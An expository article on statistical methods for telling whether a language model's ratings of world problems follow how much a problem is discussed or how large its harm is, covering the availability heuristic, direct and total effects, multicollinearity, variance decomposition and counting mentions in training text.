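# Separating how much a problem is discussed from how large it is, when the two are correlated

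## Two explanations that predict the same correlation

People generally write more about large problems than about small ones, so it is hard to tell whether someone's judgment of a problem's importance reflects its size or how much it is discussed. A person who ranks malaria above tornadoes may be thinking of the harm malaria does, or may have come across malaria more often. Psychologists and media researchers have worked on this difficulty since the early 1970s. It also arises with language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of writing and can then answer questions about which problems matter most.

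Suppose a researcher asks such a model to rate the importance of 40 world problems from 0 to 100. For each problem, she looks up how many deaths it causes in a year and how many news articles mention it. The ratings correlate with deaths and with mentions at .56 each (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and deaths and mentions correlate with each other at .49. These correlations alone don't show whether the ratings reflect harm or attention.

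Each problem on the list is an *item*, and its rating is its *judged importance*. Mentions in a stated source, such as a newspaper archive, measure an item's *discussion volume*. Deaths measure its *magnitude*, which is its size on a stated scale of harm. Another common scale is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability.

The *discussion hypothesis* holds that a model's importance ratings change with how much a problem is discussed, even when its magnitude stays the same. In the pure form of this hypothesis, magnitude has no separate effect, and the ratings correlate with deaths only because deadlier problems get more coverage. The *magnitude hypothesis* holds that the ratings follow magnitude and correlate with mentions only because larger problems are mentioned more. A model may also respond to both, which is the mixed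 case.

| | Discussion hypothesis (pure form) | Magnitude hypothesis | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ratings with discussion | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Correlation of ratings with magnitude | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Coefficients with both predictors in one regression | Discussion positive, magnitude near zero | Magnitude positive, discussion near zero | Both positive |
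| Small problem with heavy coverage | High rating | Low rating | In between |
| Large problem with little coverage | Low rating | High rating | In between |

The simple correlations have the same sign in every column. The columns differ only on the regression coefficients, which estimate each predictor's contribution with the other held fixed, and on the *discordant items*, which are problems that are high on one predictor and low on the other.

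### Availability and real frequency

The discussion hypothesis resembles an older idea in psychology. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. For example, a person estimating the divorce rate in her town may think of divorces among her acquaintances and conclude that the rate is high if several come to mind immediately.

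Tversky and Kahneman point out on the opening pages of their paper that ease of recall is a valid clue to frequency, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. The errors come from the other things that make an example easy to recall. A correlation between people's estimates and the true frequencies is therefore poor evidence of how people made their estimates, since they could produce one either by keeping an accurate tally or by going by ease of recall.

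To tell the two explanations apart, Tversky and Kahneman recorded lists of names in which the less numerous sex was easier to recall. Each list had 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some listeners tried to recall the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Different listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The result shows the direction of the effect but little about its strength, because 19 and 20 are almost equal. It doesn't show whether fame would also have hidden a difference of 10 against 29.

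Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the mixed case. In it, 68 people heard twenty pairs of words, each two or three times, and then judged how often each pair had occurred. Half of the pairs were related in meaning or sound, such as "knife–fork" or "gown–clown", and half were unrelated. People gave higher answers for pairs that had occurred more often, and also for related pairs, although these had occurred exactly as often as the unrelated ones. The experimenters could tell that real frequency and ease of association both affected the judgments because they had varied each independently of the other.

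Availability explains at most how heavy discussion could inflate a person's idea of a problem's size. The step from size to importance needs its own evidence, because someone may know that tornadoes kill few people and still rate them as important for reasons unrelated to memory. Psychologists soon applied availability to judgments of causes of death, with news coverage in place of fame. Research on the news media took up the same three quantities at about the same time. In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), Funkhouser compared coverage of major issues with public opinion and with the realities behind the issues, and disputed the assumption that the media give a useful picture of what is going on.

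### Three arrows

Both hypotheses involve the same three causal links. Magnitude increases discussion, because reporters, researchers and charities write about things that kill people. Discussion may influence judgment, through availability or something like it. Magnitude may also influence judgment in ways that do not depend on the amount of coverage, such as when a doctor sees patients or a reader looks up a death rate.

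The amount of discussion also depends on things other than magnitude, such as novelty, drama, the nationality of the victims and whether there is somebody to blame. If it depended on magnitude alone, the two would always rise and fall together, and no set of ratings could separate them.

A little algebra shows how far simple correlations can go. Put all three variables on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *a* be the strength of the arrow from magnitude to discussion, *b* that of the arrow from discussion to judgment, and *c* that of the arrow from magnitude to judgment by other routes. If nothing else connects the three variables, then

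- correlation of magnitude with judgment = *c* + *ab*
- correlation of discussion with judgment = *b* + *ac*

The pure discussion hypothesis sets *c* to zero, and the magnitude hypothesis sets *b* to zero. If *a* is .7 and the remaining arrow into judgment is .8, the ratings correlate at .80 with discussion and .56 with magnitude under the discussion hypothesis. Under the magnitude hypothesis, they correlate at .56 with discussion and .80 with magnitude. The larger correlation therefore seems to show which hypothesis is correct.

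It would, if researchers could measure both predictors perfectly. If the magnitude hypothesis is true, with these strengths, but the death figures correlate at only .7 with the true size of the problems, the ratings' correlation with the death figures drops from .80 to .56. That is the same as their correlation with mentions, and the death figures correlate with mentions at .49. If the discussion hypothesis is true instead, and the article count correlates at .7 with the real amount of discussion, the three correlations are again .56, .56 and .49. A mixed model without measurement error gives the same three correlations if *b* and *c* are both about .38 and *a* is .49.

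Three different judges could have produced the three correlations found in the list of 40 problems. A regression with both predictors cannot distinguish them, because its standardized coefficients (the change in the rating, in standard deviations, for one standard deviation of a predictor with the other fixed) depend only on those correlations. Both coefficients are .38 for all three judges. The researcher needs information beyond the correlations, which could be knowledge of how good her measures are, items for which the hypotheses predict very different ratings, or an experiment.

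### Total and direct effects

Even with perfect measures, the two coefficients in such a regression have different interpretations. The *total effect* of magnitude on judgment is the whole change in judgment that a change in magnitude would produce, by any route. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the *direct effect* as the sensitivity of the outcome to the cause while all other factors in the analysis stay fixed. He illustrates it with lawsuits over discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect her qualifications, which affect whether she gets the job, but the court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently had she been a man with everything else the same. For world problems, the direct effect of magnitude is the difference in rating between a larger and a smaller problem that receive equal coverage.

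In *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a guide for physics education researchers, Adlakha and Kuo (2023) simulated ten million cases in which one variable affects an outcome both directly and through a second variable. The simulation fits the problem here if the first variable stands for magnitude, the second for discussion and the outcome for judgment. Magnitude then affects discussion with a strength of .20, discussion affects judgment with a strength of .65, and magnitude affects judgment directly with a strength of .35. The total effect of magnitude on judgment is therefore .35 + (.20 × .65) = .48.

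A regression of judgment on magnitude alone gave a coefficient of .48, the correct total effect. When Adlakha and Kuo added discussion to the regression, the coefficient of magnitude fell to .35. The missing .13 was a real effect of magnitude, which increased discussion and thereby raised judgments. Controlling for discussion removed this indirect effect. The coefficient of discussion was .72 with discussion alone in the regression and .65 once magnitude was added. That difference of .07 was spurious, since it arose only because magnitude drives both discussion and judgment.

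So one regression gives the total effect of discussion but only the direct effect of magnitude. Comparing .65 with .35 and concluding that discussion matters nearly twice as much is a mistake, because the total effect of magnitude is .48. Epidemiologists call this the "Table 2 fallacy", the habit of listing all the coefficients of one model and reading each as a comparable effect. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Westreich and Greenland popularized the term in 2013. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhea in western Kenya, gives the remedy, which is to estimate the total effects in two separate regressions, one with both predictors and one without the variable on the path.

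The pure discussion hypothesis is the extreme case, in which magnitude affects ratings only through discussion. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that the adjusted coefficient is exactly zero in such a case. But this judge still gives larger problems higher ratings as long as coverage keeps pace with harm, so the ratings can be a fair guide to size even when the magnitude coefficient is zero.

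Controlling for discussion can also increase the coefficient of magnitude. Smit and colleagues simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, assuming that education makes women less likely to smoke, that smoking raises the risk, and that education also raises the risk by other routes. The more educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher before adjustment for smoking and 13 points higher after it, because the adjustment removed the reduction in risk that came from less smoking. The same could happen with a list of problems that includes both old, chronic diseases and rare, spectacular disasters. The larger problems on such a list may get less coverage, and controlling for discussion would then raise the coefficient of magnitude above its total effect.

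Which effect to estimate depends on the purpose. To find out whether a model's ratings can substitute for a table of harms, we need only the total effect, regardless of the route by which it occurs. The discussion hypothesis and the magnitude hypothesis differ on the route, so testing them against each other requires estimating direct effects, which depends more heavily on correct causal assumptions.

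This causal picture could be wrong in two ways. First, it may omit something that affects both discussion and judgment. A problem that threatens future generations, for example, may cause few deaths this year but get much coverage and a high rating because of that threat. Discussion will then have a positive coefficient even though the amount of coverage did not affect the judgment. Second, discussion may affect magnitude rather than the reverse. Adlakha and Kuo show that a chain, in which one variable causes a second and the second causes a third, gives the same regression results as a fork, in which the middle variable causes both of the others. If the coefficient on discussion drops to zero once magnitude enters the regression, the result is usually read as a fork in which magnitude causes both discussion and judgment. But the result would be the same if discussion changed magnitude and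 magnitude changed judgment. That is far-fetched for deaths from earthquakes, but less so for recorded cases of a disease that people report more often after publicity.

### Content and quantity in a language model

So far the judge could have been a person, who might also know about malaria from having had it or from working in a hospital. A language model has learned how many people malaria kills from what people wrote. Magnitude can therefore affect the model's judgment only through text. The third arrow now runs through the *content* of the text, meaning what it reports about how large a problem is, while the competing path runs through the *quantity* of text that mentions the problem.

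The amount of text about a problem can differ greatly from the amount of harm the text reports. A single table of mortality statistics may contain all the information needed to judge the size of a neglected disease, while a thousand articles about one fatal shark attack report only one death. For a language model, the discussion hypothesis is that more text about a problem raises the model's rating of it, even when the reported harm is the same. The magnitude hypothesis is that reports of greater harm raise the rating when the amount of text is the same.

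McCombs and Shaw made much the same distinction for newspaper readers in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a founding study of how the news affects what the public thinks is important. They wrote that readers learn about an issue from a story and also learn how much importance to attach to it from the amount of information in the story and the story's position.

Repetition alone could raise a rating, because training makes words and associations that occur often in the training text more probable in a model's output. When a model is asked which problems matter, it may favor a problem whose name has occurred many times, often near words such as "crisis", for reasons unrelated to any figure for deaths. *CogBias (2026)*, a study of cognitive biases in language models, draws on earlier literature to raise the possibility that models give too much weight to information that is frequent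 in their training data, but does not present this as a finding.

Some measurements fit this account. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They measured pretraining exposure by counting how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occur in that text, then had the models judge which of two was more popular. The larger model's rankings correlated with the counts at .795 on average. That figure is inflated because the sample contains only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned entities of each type. The correlation was .51 among the most mentioned alone and .31 among the least mentioned. A count of mentions is also nearly a measure of popularity, so it is sensible for a model to judge popularity by exposure. It would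 be an error to judge harm the same way, and whether models do so is a separate question.

A second hint comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during later stages of training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens (2025)* reports that common English words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, in all ten models under one prompt and in seven or eight of the ten under two others. The pattern remained after controlling for how positive or negative each word is. The analysis is correlational, and it used word frequencies in English at large, not in the models' training text.

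The amount of text about a problem can also affect a model's rating by changing what the model knows. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models recall facts about popular entities more accurately than facts about obscure ones. A model may therefore rate a neglected disease low because it never properly learned the death toll, and would rate it higher if given the number. Another model may know the toll and rate the disease low anyway. A regression would show an effect of discussion in both cases, but only the second model's rating depends on the amount of text once the content is known. Asking each model for the death toll before asking for the rating would help tell the two cases apart.

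People who believe a problem is serious write about it more and describe it as serious. Articles about a problem usually include an opinion of it, so a count of mentions partly counts endorsements of the view that the problem is serious. To fully separate the amount of writing from its content, a researcher would have to record what the documents claim about the problem's size and seriousness, as well as how many documents there are.

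Some tests labeled "availability" do not address this question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs (2024)* asks a model for the probability of an outcome, once with a recent example of that outcome in the prompt and once without. This tests the effect of one example in the prompt. Even if a model gives the same answer both times, its ratings of world problems could still depend on how often each problem appeared in its training text.

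## Regression with both predictors, and what multicollinearity costs

The coefficients in a regression with both predictors depend only on the correlations among judgment, magnitude and discussion. Suppose the researcher has a new list of 40 problems, and a model's ratings correlate at .80 with magnitude and at .75 with discussion. Suppose also that the list has two versions, a ".70 list" and a ".90 list", named for the correlation between magnitude and discussion in each.

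### The formulas

Let *m* be the correlation of judgment with magnitude, *d* that of judgment with discussion, *r* that between the two predictors, and *n* the number of items. Then

- standardized coefficient of magnitude = (*m* − *dr*) / (1 − *r*²)
- standardized coefficient of discussion = (*d* − *mr*) / (1 − *r*²)
- partial correlation of judgment with magnitude = (*m* − *dr*) / √[(1 − *d*²)(1 − *r*²)]
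- partial correlation of judgment with discussion = (*d* − *mr*) / √[(1 − *m*²)(1 − *r*²)]
- R² = (*m*² + *d*² − 2*mdr*) / (1 − *r*²)
- variance inflation factor (VIF) = 1 / (1 − *r*²)
- standard error of either coefficient = √[(1 − R²) / ((*n* − 3)(1 − *r*²))]

R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the two predictors together account for. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated coefficient and the true one. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The variance inflation factor (VIF) is how many times larger a coefficient's variance (the square of its standard error) is than it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated.

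The numerator for discussion is the observed correlation with discussion minus the correlation that a judge who followed magnitude alone would produce. On the .70 list, magnitude alone would produce a correlation of .80 × .70 = .56. The observed correlation is .75, which leaves .19, and dividing by .51 gives a coefficient of .37. On the .90 list, magnitude alone would produce a correlation of .72, which leaves only .03, and dividing by .19 gives a coefficient of .16.

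| | .70 list | .90 list |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of magnitude | .54 | .66 |
| Coefficient of discussion | .37 | .16 |
| Standard error of each | .12 | .22 |
| 95% interval for magnitude | .29 to .79 | .20 to 1.11 |
| 95% interval for discussion | .12 to .62 | −.30 to .61 |
| Partial correlation with magnitude | .58 | .43 |
| Partial correlation with discussion | .44 | .11 |
| R² | .71 | .64 |
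| VIF | 1.96 | 5.26 |

The ratings have the same simple correlations with both predictors on the two lists. On the .70 list, both intervals exclude zero, so if the researcher has measured both predictors well and left out no common cause, she has evidence for the mixed case. On the .90 list, she can still reject the pure discussion hypothesis, because the interval for magnitude excludes zero. But she can't distinguish the magnitude hypothesis from the mixed case, because the interval for discussion includes zero and .41, the value at which discussion would matter as much as magnitude.

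### What "holding magnitude fixed" means

The researcher doesn't have pairs of problems that are equally large and differ only in coverage, so she holds magnitude fixed by arithmetic, using the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. She first predicts each problem's discussion from its magnitude and subtracts the prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual. Suppose that on the .70 list tornadoes are one standard deviation below average in magnitude and half a standard deviation above average in discussion. A problem of that size should be .70 standard deviations below average in discussion, so tornadoes have a residual of +1.2 and get far more coverage than their size predicts. She then regresses the ratings on these residuals. The slope is .37, the same as the coefficient of discussion in the regression with both predictors. If she also subtracts from each rating the part that magnitude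 predicts, the correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation, .44.

The coefficient of discussion therefore depends only on the part of discussion that magnitude does not predict. The residuals contain 51 percent of the original variance in discussion on the .70 list and 19 percent on the .90 list. On the .90 list, problems of similar size differ little in how much they are discussed, so the ratings give little information about the effect of those differences. The VIF is the reciprocal of the share of variance left in the residuals.

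This regression compares different problems whose coverage nobody has manipulated. Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn’t a disease that needs curing*, warns against reading a coefficient as the result of changing one predictor while holding the other constant. When the predictors are strongly correlated, such a change could hardly occur.

### Less precision, but no bias

Multicollinearity makes the coefficient estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Vanhove simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations in which two predictors correlated at .98 and the true coefficient of one of them was 0.4. The estimates of that coefficient were often far off, and many had the wrong sign, but their average was 0.4. The confidence intervals were wider than for uncorrelated predictors, and they contained the true value as often as expected from their stated confidence level.

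Morrissey and Ruxton (2018), in *Multiple Regression Is Not Multiple Regressions*, simulated regressions with predictors correlated from −.99 to .99, in samples of 10 and of 100. When a predictor had no effect, its estimate was still statistically significant in almost exactly 5 percent of the simulations, the test's intended false-positive rate, however strong the correlation. They object to the common statement that multicollinearity "inflates" standard errors, because it suggests that the errors are larger than they should be. In their view the errors are correct, because separating two direct effects is harder than measuring one overall association.

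The two lists are consistent with this. The coefficient of discussion is .37 on one and .16 on the other because the lists describe two different judges. Vanhove points out that changing the correlation between the predictors while keeping their correlations with the outcome fixed also changes the true coefficients. Suppose instead that the judge from the .70 list, with the same coefficients and the same unexplained variance, rated 40 problems on which the predictors correlate at .90. The estimated coefficients would still average .54 and .37, but their standard errors would rise from .12 to .20. The researcher would then fail to find a significant effect of discussion more than half the time, although the effect is real.

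Bias comes from sources other than collinearity, such as measurement error or a missing common cause. *Causation, not collinearity* (Froman Walmsley and Morrissey, 2022) describes another source in research on the evolution of brain size, where a predictor may partly be a consequence of the outcome. Readers' judgments can likewise affect coverage, because editors cover what their readers consider important. A regression of readers' judgments on coverage would then be biased even if coverage and magnitude were uncorrelated.

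When two predictors have a strong positive correlation, a sample that overestimates one effect will tend to underestimate the other, as Williams (2025) explains in *Multicollinearity*, a set of course notes. In his example of 100 cases, the outcome correlates at .24 with one predictor and at .25 with the other, and the predictors correlate at .95. The standardized coefficients are .03 and .23, even though the two correlations with the outcome are almost equal. Neither coefficient is significantly different from zero, and they don't differ significantly from each other (*p* = .75), but together the two predictors account for a statistically significant share of the variance in the outcome.

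On the .90 list, likewise, the researcher knows the sum of the two coefficients fairly well, at .82 with a standard error of .10. She can be confident that a problem one standard deviation higher on both magnitude and discussion gets a much higher rating. But the difference between the coefficients is .50 with a standard error of .44, so she doesn't know how much of the effect to attribute to each predictor. If the ratings had correlated with discussion at .72 instead of .75, the coefficient of discussion would have been zero, and if that correlation had been .80, the two coefficients would have been equal. With 40 items, a correlation of .75 has a standard error of about .07, so chance could easily produce either result.

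The correlation matters little if the goal is only to predict the ratings of similar problems, because the errors in the two coefficients largely cancel. Morrissey and Ruxton give an example with 30 observations and predictors that correlate at .9. Each coefficient has a standard error of .36. For an observation that is high on both predictors, the standard error of the prediction is only .16, but it would be .51 if the errors in the coefficients were independent.

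### The variance that both predictors explain

Researchers often ask how much of the variance in judgment each predictor explains. On the .70 list, magnitude alone explains .80² = .64 of the variance, and discussion alone explains .75² = .56. Together they explain .71, so most of what they explain must overlap. The unique part of a predictor is the amount by which R² rises when the researcher adds that predictor to the other:

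- unique to magnitude: .71 − .56 = .15
- unique to discussion: .71 − .64 = .07
- shared: .71 − .15 − .07 = .49

The shared part is more than two-thirds of the total explained variance. A common way of assigning it is to enter the predictors one after the other, but the result depends on the order the researcher chooses. Magnitude is assigned .64 and discussion .07 if magnitude goes in first, compared with .15 and .56 if discussion does. Replacing discussion with its residuals and keeping magnitude as it is, which Vanhove calls residualizing, assigns the shared part to magnitude, just as entering magnitude first does. The coefficient of discussion therefore stays at .37, while that of magnitude rises from .54 to .80.

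The three correlations aren't enough to assign the shared part to either predictor, because it comes from problems that are large and heavily discussed, or small and little discussed. For these problems, both hypotheses predict nearly the same ratings. A researcher who knows that magnitude causes discussion, and not the reverse, may credit magnitude with the whole .64 as its total contribution, but she can't learn the causal direction from the correlations.

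The shared part can be negative. In another of Morrissey and Ruxton's examples, the predictors correlate at .5, and one has an effect of 0.5 while the other has an effect of −0.25. The predictor with the negative effect has no simple correlation with the outcome, because its own effect and its association with the other predictor cancel. A judge who marked down problems for being heavily publicized could produce this pattern. Discussion would then help explain the judge's ratings only when the regression also included magnitude.

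The psychologist David Budescu introduced *dominance analysis* in 1993. *A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach for relative importance analysis* (2018) describes a predictor's importance under this method as the average rise in R² when the researcher adds it to every possible subset of the other predictors. On the .70 list, magnitude raises R² by .64 on its own and by .15 when discussion is already in the regression, so its importance is .39. Discussion raises R² by .56 on its own and by .07 after magnitude, so its importance is .32. The two values add up to the R² of the regression with both predictors.

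The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings, gives the same shares. It gives each member the average of what they add over all the orders in which the members could join. With two predictors, each gets its unique part and half of the shared part. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to unify measures of this kind for a wider class of regressions.

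Splitting the shared part in half is a reasonable way to describe how useful each predictor is for prediction, but it doesn't test the discussion hypothesis. Suppose a judge follows magnitude alone, the judge's ratings correlate with magnitude at .80, and the two predictors correlate at .70. Discussion then has a coefficient of zero and explains no variance of its own, but dominance analysis still gives it .16 of the .64 explained, or about a quarter. A reader who took that share as the influence of discussion would wrongly conclude that discussion had influenced the judge. *Revenue-based Attribution Modeling for Online Advertising* (2017) notes that the attributions are never negative, so the method would also fail to show when a judge marks publicized problems down.

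### How many items a list needs

The formula for the standard error can be turned around to give the number of items for a chosen precision:

*n* = 3 + (1 − R²) / (SE² × (1 − *r*²))

If R² is .70 and the researcher wants a standard error of .10, she needs about 33 items when the predictors are uncorrelated, 62 when they correlate at .70, 161 at .90, and 311 at .95. Morrissey and Ruxton recommend using the VIF this way, as a guide to how much larger a sample must be to match the precision of a regression with one predictor.

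A standard error of .10 may still be too large to detect a small effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the discussion coefficient at the 5 percent significance level, the researcher needs about 35 items on the .70 list, where the coefficient is .37, and about 590 on the .90 list, where it is .16. It is harder to show that one predictor matters more than the other. On the .70 list, 40 items are enough to show that each coefficient is above zero, but she needs about 550 for the same chance of detecting the .17 difference between them.

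Unless the two predictors are perfectly correlated, more data reduces the standard errors, even if the predictors are just as correlated in the new items. O'Brien makes this point in reply to an econometrics textbook that says otherwise. He also cites the econometrician Arthur Goldberger, who complained that textbooks devote many pages to multicollinearity and few to small samples. Goldberger suggested that small samples lacked an impressive name and proposed "micronumerosity".

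The researcher can easily collect more ratings from a language model by varying the wording of the question or asking it many times, but *n* in the formula is the number of items. If she asks about each of her 40 problems in 100 wordings, she has 4,000 ratings but still only 40 pairs of values for magnitude and discussion. Entering the ratings as 4,000 independent cases would give a standard error of about .012 on the .70 list, a tenth of the original figure. This is far too small, because the ratings of one problem are not independent. For example, under every wording the model may rate child malnutrition higher than its magnitude and discussion imply.

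Suppose the predictors leave .29 of the variance in the ratings from one wording unexplained, of which .09 is noise from the wording and .20 reflects peculiarities of the individual problems. Averaging over more wordings can remove only the .09, so the standard error can fall from .12 to .10 but no further. Adding 17 items to the list, with one wording each, would reduce the error by the same amount, and adding more items would reduce it further. Averaging over more human raters has the same limit as averaging over wordings. Extra raters show how much people disagree, but they add no new problems on which size and coverage differ.

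There may not be 161 world problems with usable figures for both harm and coverage. Splitting malaria into malaria in Kenya, malaria in Uganda and so on would lengthen the list, but anything peculiar about how the model rates malaria would probably affect all of these items, so they would add less information than the same number of separate problems.

The researcher can also reduce the unexplained variance by adding another predictor of the ratings, such as whether a problem mainly affects children. If this raised R² on the .70 list from .71 to .85 and the new predictor were uncorrelated with the other two, the standard error would fall from .12 to .09. The new predictor should not be a result of a problem's size or of how much it is discussed. Choosing more problems that are large but little discussed, or small but much discussed, lowers *r*, so she needs fewer items.

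### The usual remedies

Many researchers treat a VIF above some limit as a sign that a regression is unreliable. Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, reports that recommended limits range from 2 to 10 and that none is generally accepted. The list with a correlation of .90 has a VIF of 5.26, which is acceptable under a limit of 10 but not under a limit of 4.

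O'Brien objects that the VIF is only one of several things that determine the standard error. He compares a regression that has a VIF of 1.25, 100 cases and an R² of .40 with one that has a VIF of 20, 397 cases and an R² of .90. The coefficient in the second regression has a variance one-third smaller, even though most reviewers would worry about its VIF. Similarly, a .90 list with 161 items gives more precise coefficients than a .70 list with 40. O'Brien also argues that a high VIF is no reason to doubt a coefficient that is significant in spite of it. The coefficient of magnitude on the .90 list is an example.

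A low VIF doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients either. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a score below the limit doesn't make significant results among correlated variables more credible. The .70 list would pass nearly every limit in use, but its coefficient for discussion can still be wrong if the researcher has measured magnitude badly.

If the researcher leaves magnitude out, discussion gets a coefficient of .75 with a standard error of about .11 on either list. On the .70 list, that .75 combines discussion's direct effect of .37 with .38 that comes from magnitude (.54 × .70). The estimate is precise, but it no longer helps her choose between the hypotheses. Leaving discussion out is right when she wants the total effect of magnitude, even if the predictors are only weakly correlated.

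In *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) related global temperatures from 1880 to 2014 to carbon dioxide emissions, with calendar year as a second predictor to separate emissions from long-term fluctuations. Emissions and year correlated at .93. Following one diagnostic procedure would mean removing emissions, the variable whose effect they wanted to study. They also warn that researchers can use such omissions to produce a final model that supports their preferred hypothesis.

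**Stepwise selection** is a procedure in which a computer program first adds the predictor most strongly correlated with the outcome, then keeps adding others as long as they are significant. On the .90 list it would add magnitude and then stop, because discussion adds nothing significant. The final model would contain magnitude alone, with a coefficient of .80, and would look like clear support for the magnitude hypothesis. But if the ratings had correlated at .81 with discussion instead of .75, the program would have added discussion first and left magnitude out. Sampling error alone could cause that change. In both cases the output shows a single significant coefficient and doesn't show how close the choice was. Morrissey and Ruxton add that any such procedure removes correlated predictors disproportionately often, because their coefficients are the least precise, and that the remaining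 coefficients are then biased.

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, which biases the estimates but makes them vary less from sample to sample. With two predictors, this amounts to replacing each 1 in the table of correlations among the predictors with 1 plus the penalty. The penalty also makes the coefficients of correlated predictors more alike. On the .90 list, a penalty of .1 changes them from .66 and .16 to .51 and .26, and a penalty of .3 changes them to .41 and .29.

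This can be useful for prediction, but it is harmful when the question is whether one coefficient is zero. If a judge follows magnitude alone, the judge's ratings correlate with magnitude at .80, and the two predictors correlate at .90, ordinary regression gives discussion a coefficient of zero on average. Ridge regression with a penalty of .1 gives it .18. In Vanhove's simulations, too, the weaker predictor's coefficient moves away from zero and the stronger one's moves toward it. A researcher who used ridge regression here would tend to find the mixed case whether or not it was true.

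Predicting ratings from the ratio of discussion to magnitude alone, such as news articles per death, assumes that ten times as many deaths lower a rating exactly as much as ten times as many articles raise it. This is because, on a logarithmic scale, the ratio is the log of articles minus the log of deaths. Neither hypothesis implies that the two effects are equal and opposite.

Correlating the ratings with the ratio of articles to deaths can be badly misleading. Suppose the magnitude and discussion scores on the .70 list are logarithms with equal standard deviations. The ratings then correlate at −.06 with the log ratio, which suggests that relative coverage is irrelevant, although discussion has a coefficient of .37. If the log of deaths has a standard deviation 2.5 times that of the log of articles, the correlation becomes −.65. The judge is the same in both cases, but deaths vary more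 from problem to problem in the second and so dominate the ratio.

Using the ratio together with magnitude is legitimate, but it is the same regression in another form. With equal standard deviations and the log ratio in the same units, the ratio on the .70 list has a coefficient of .37, the same as discussion had. The coefficient of magnitude becomes .91, the sum of the two original coefficients, because discussion now rises in proportion to magnitude when the ratio is held constant. Gregorich and colleagues recommend this kind of rewriting where it makes coefficients easier to interpret. In their example, the count of one type of white blood cell correlated at .98 with the count of all white blood cells. Replacing the total with the count of the remaining cells reduced the VIF from 28 to 1.8 without losing information. On the .90 list, replacing discussion with the log ratio reduces the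 VIF from 5.26 to 1.05, but the standard error for the effect of discussion is still .22.

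## Measuring discussion and magnitude, and the false effects that errors create

The regressions so far treated each problem's discussion and magnitude as exactly known. But a count of articles depends on the search terms, and a burden figure usually comes from a statistical model. Errors in either measure can give a large coefficient to a predictor that the judge ignored.

### Counting discussion

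A researcher can measure how much a problem is discussed by counting the articles about it in a news archive, the visits to its Wikipedia page, or its mentions in a model's training text. Mentions in the training text come closest to what the discussion hypothesis is about, but few developers publish that text, and it is too long to scan in full for every name.

A searchable index makes the scan unnecessary. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of "river blindness" are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. The index covers four public collections with 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in total. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds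 on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) provides exact search for more collections, including a 2025 crawl of the web.

For models whose training text is secret, Abdallah and colleagues used Wikipedia page views instead. They checked the page views against the average log probability that each model assigns to a name's tokens, a measure of the model's familiarity with the name. The rank correlation was positive for all 22 models, ranging from .51 to .85 with an average of .70.

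Mozafari and colleagues could compare page views with how often each name appears in OLMo's training text, because that text is public. They left out views after 2024, when the text ends, since later news can make an obscure name popular. Views and counts correlated at .76 across all names, but at only .41 among the most mentioned and .10 among the least mentioned. Page views therefore separate famous names from obscure ones but are a poor guide to differences within either group. Most world problems on a researcher's list are well known, so the .41 correlation may be more relevant, although the sample included no world problems.

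Counting how often a name appears is also different from counting how often the thing is mentioned. A search that ignores capitalization counts "hearing aids" as a mention of AIDS, and "depression" can mean an illness, a slump or a weather system. Adding synonyms finds more true mentions but also more false ones. Mozafari and colleagues took alternative names from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4.1 to discard those that commonly refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States.

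Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured how much ambiguous names matter when searching for mentions of an entity. They labeled the mentions in English Wikipedia, mainly with links and *entity linking*, which uses the surrounding text to decide whether "Buffalo" is the city or the football team. They then compared these labels with plain text searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage was about the right one. The labels were right at least 97 percent of the time, even in long lists of results, while a case-sensitive search for the main name fell to 84 percent. Adding aliases did more harm than good, and a search that included every alias and ignored capitals fell to 27 percent.

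But entity linking is slow. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge (2022)* reports that linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on 128 processor cores, and OLMo's training text is about 27 terabytes.

An error that multiplies every count by the same factor doesn't change any correlation. The harmful errors are those that differ from problem to problem. For example, counting uses of a word overstates discussion of stroke more than discussion of malaria, because "stroke" has several other meanings and "malaria" has almost none.

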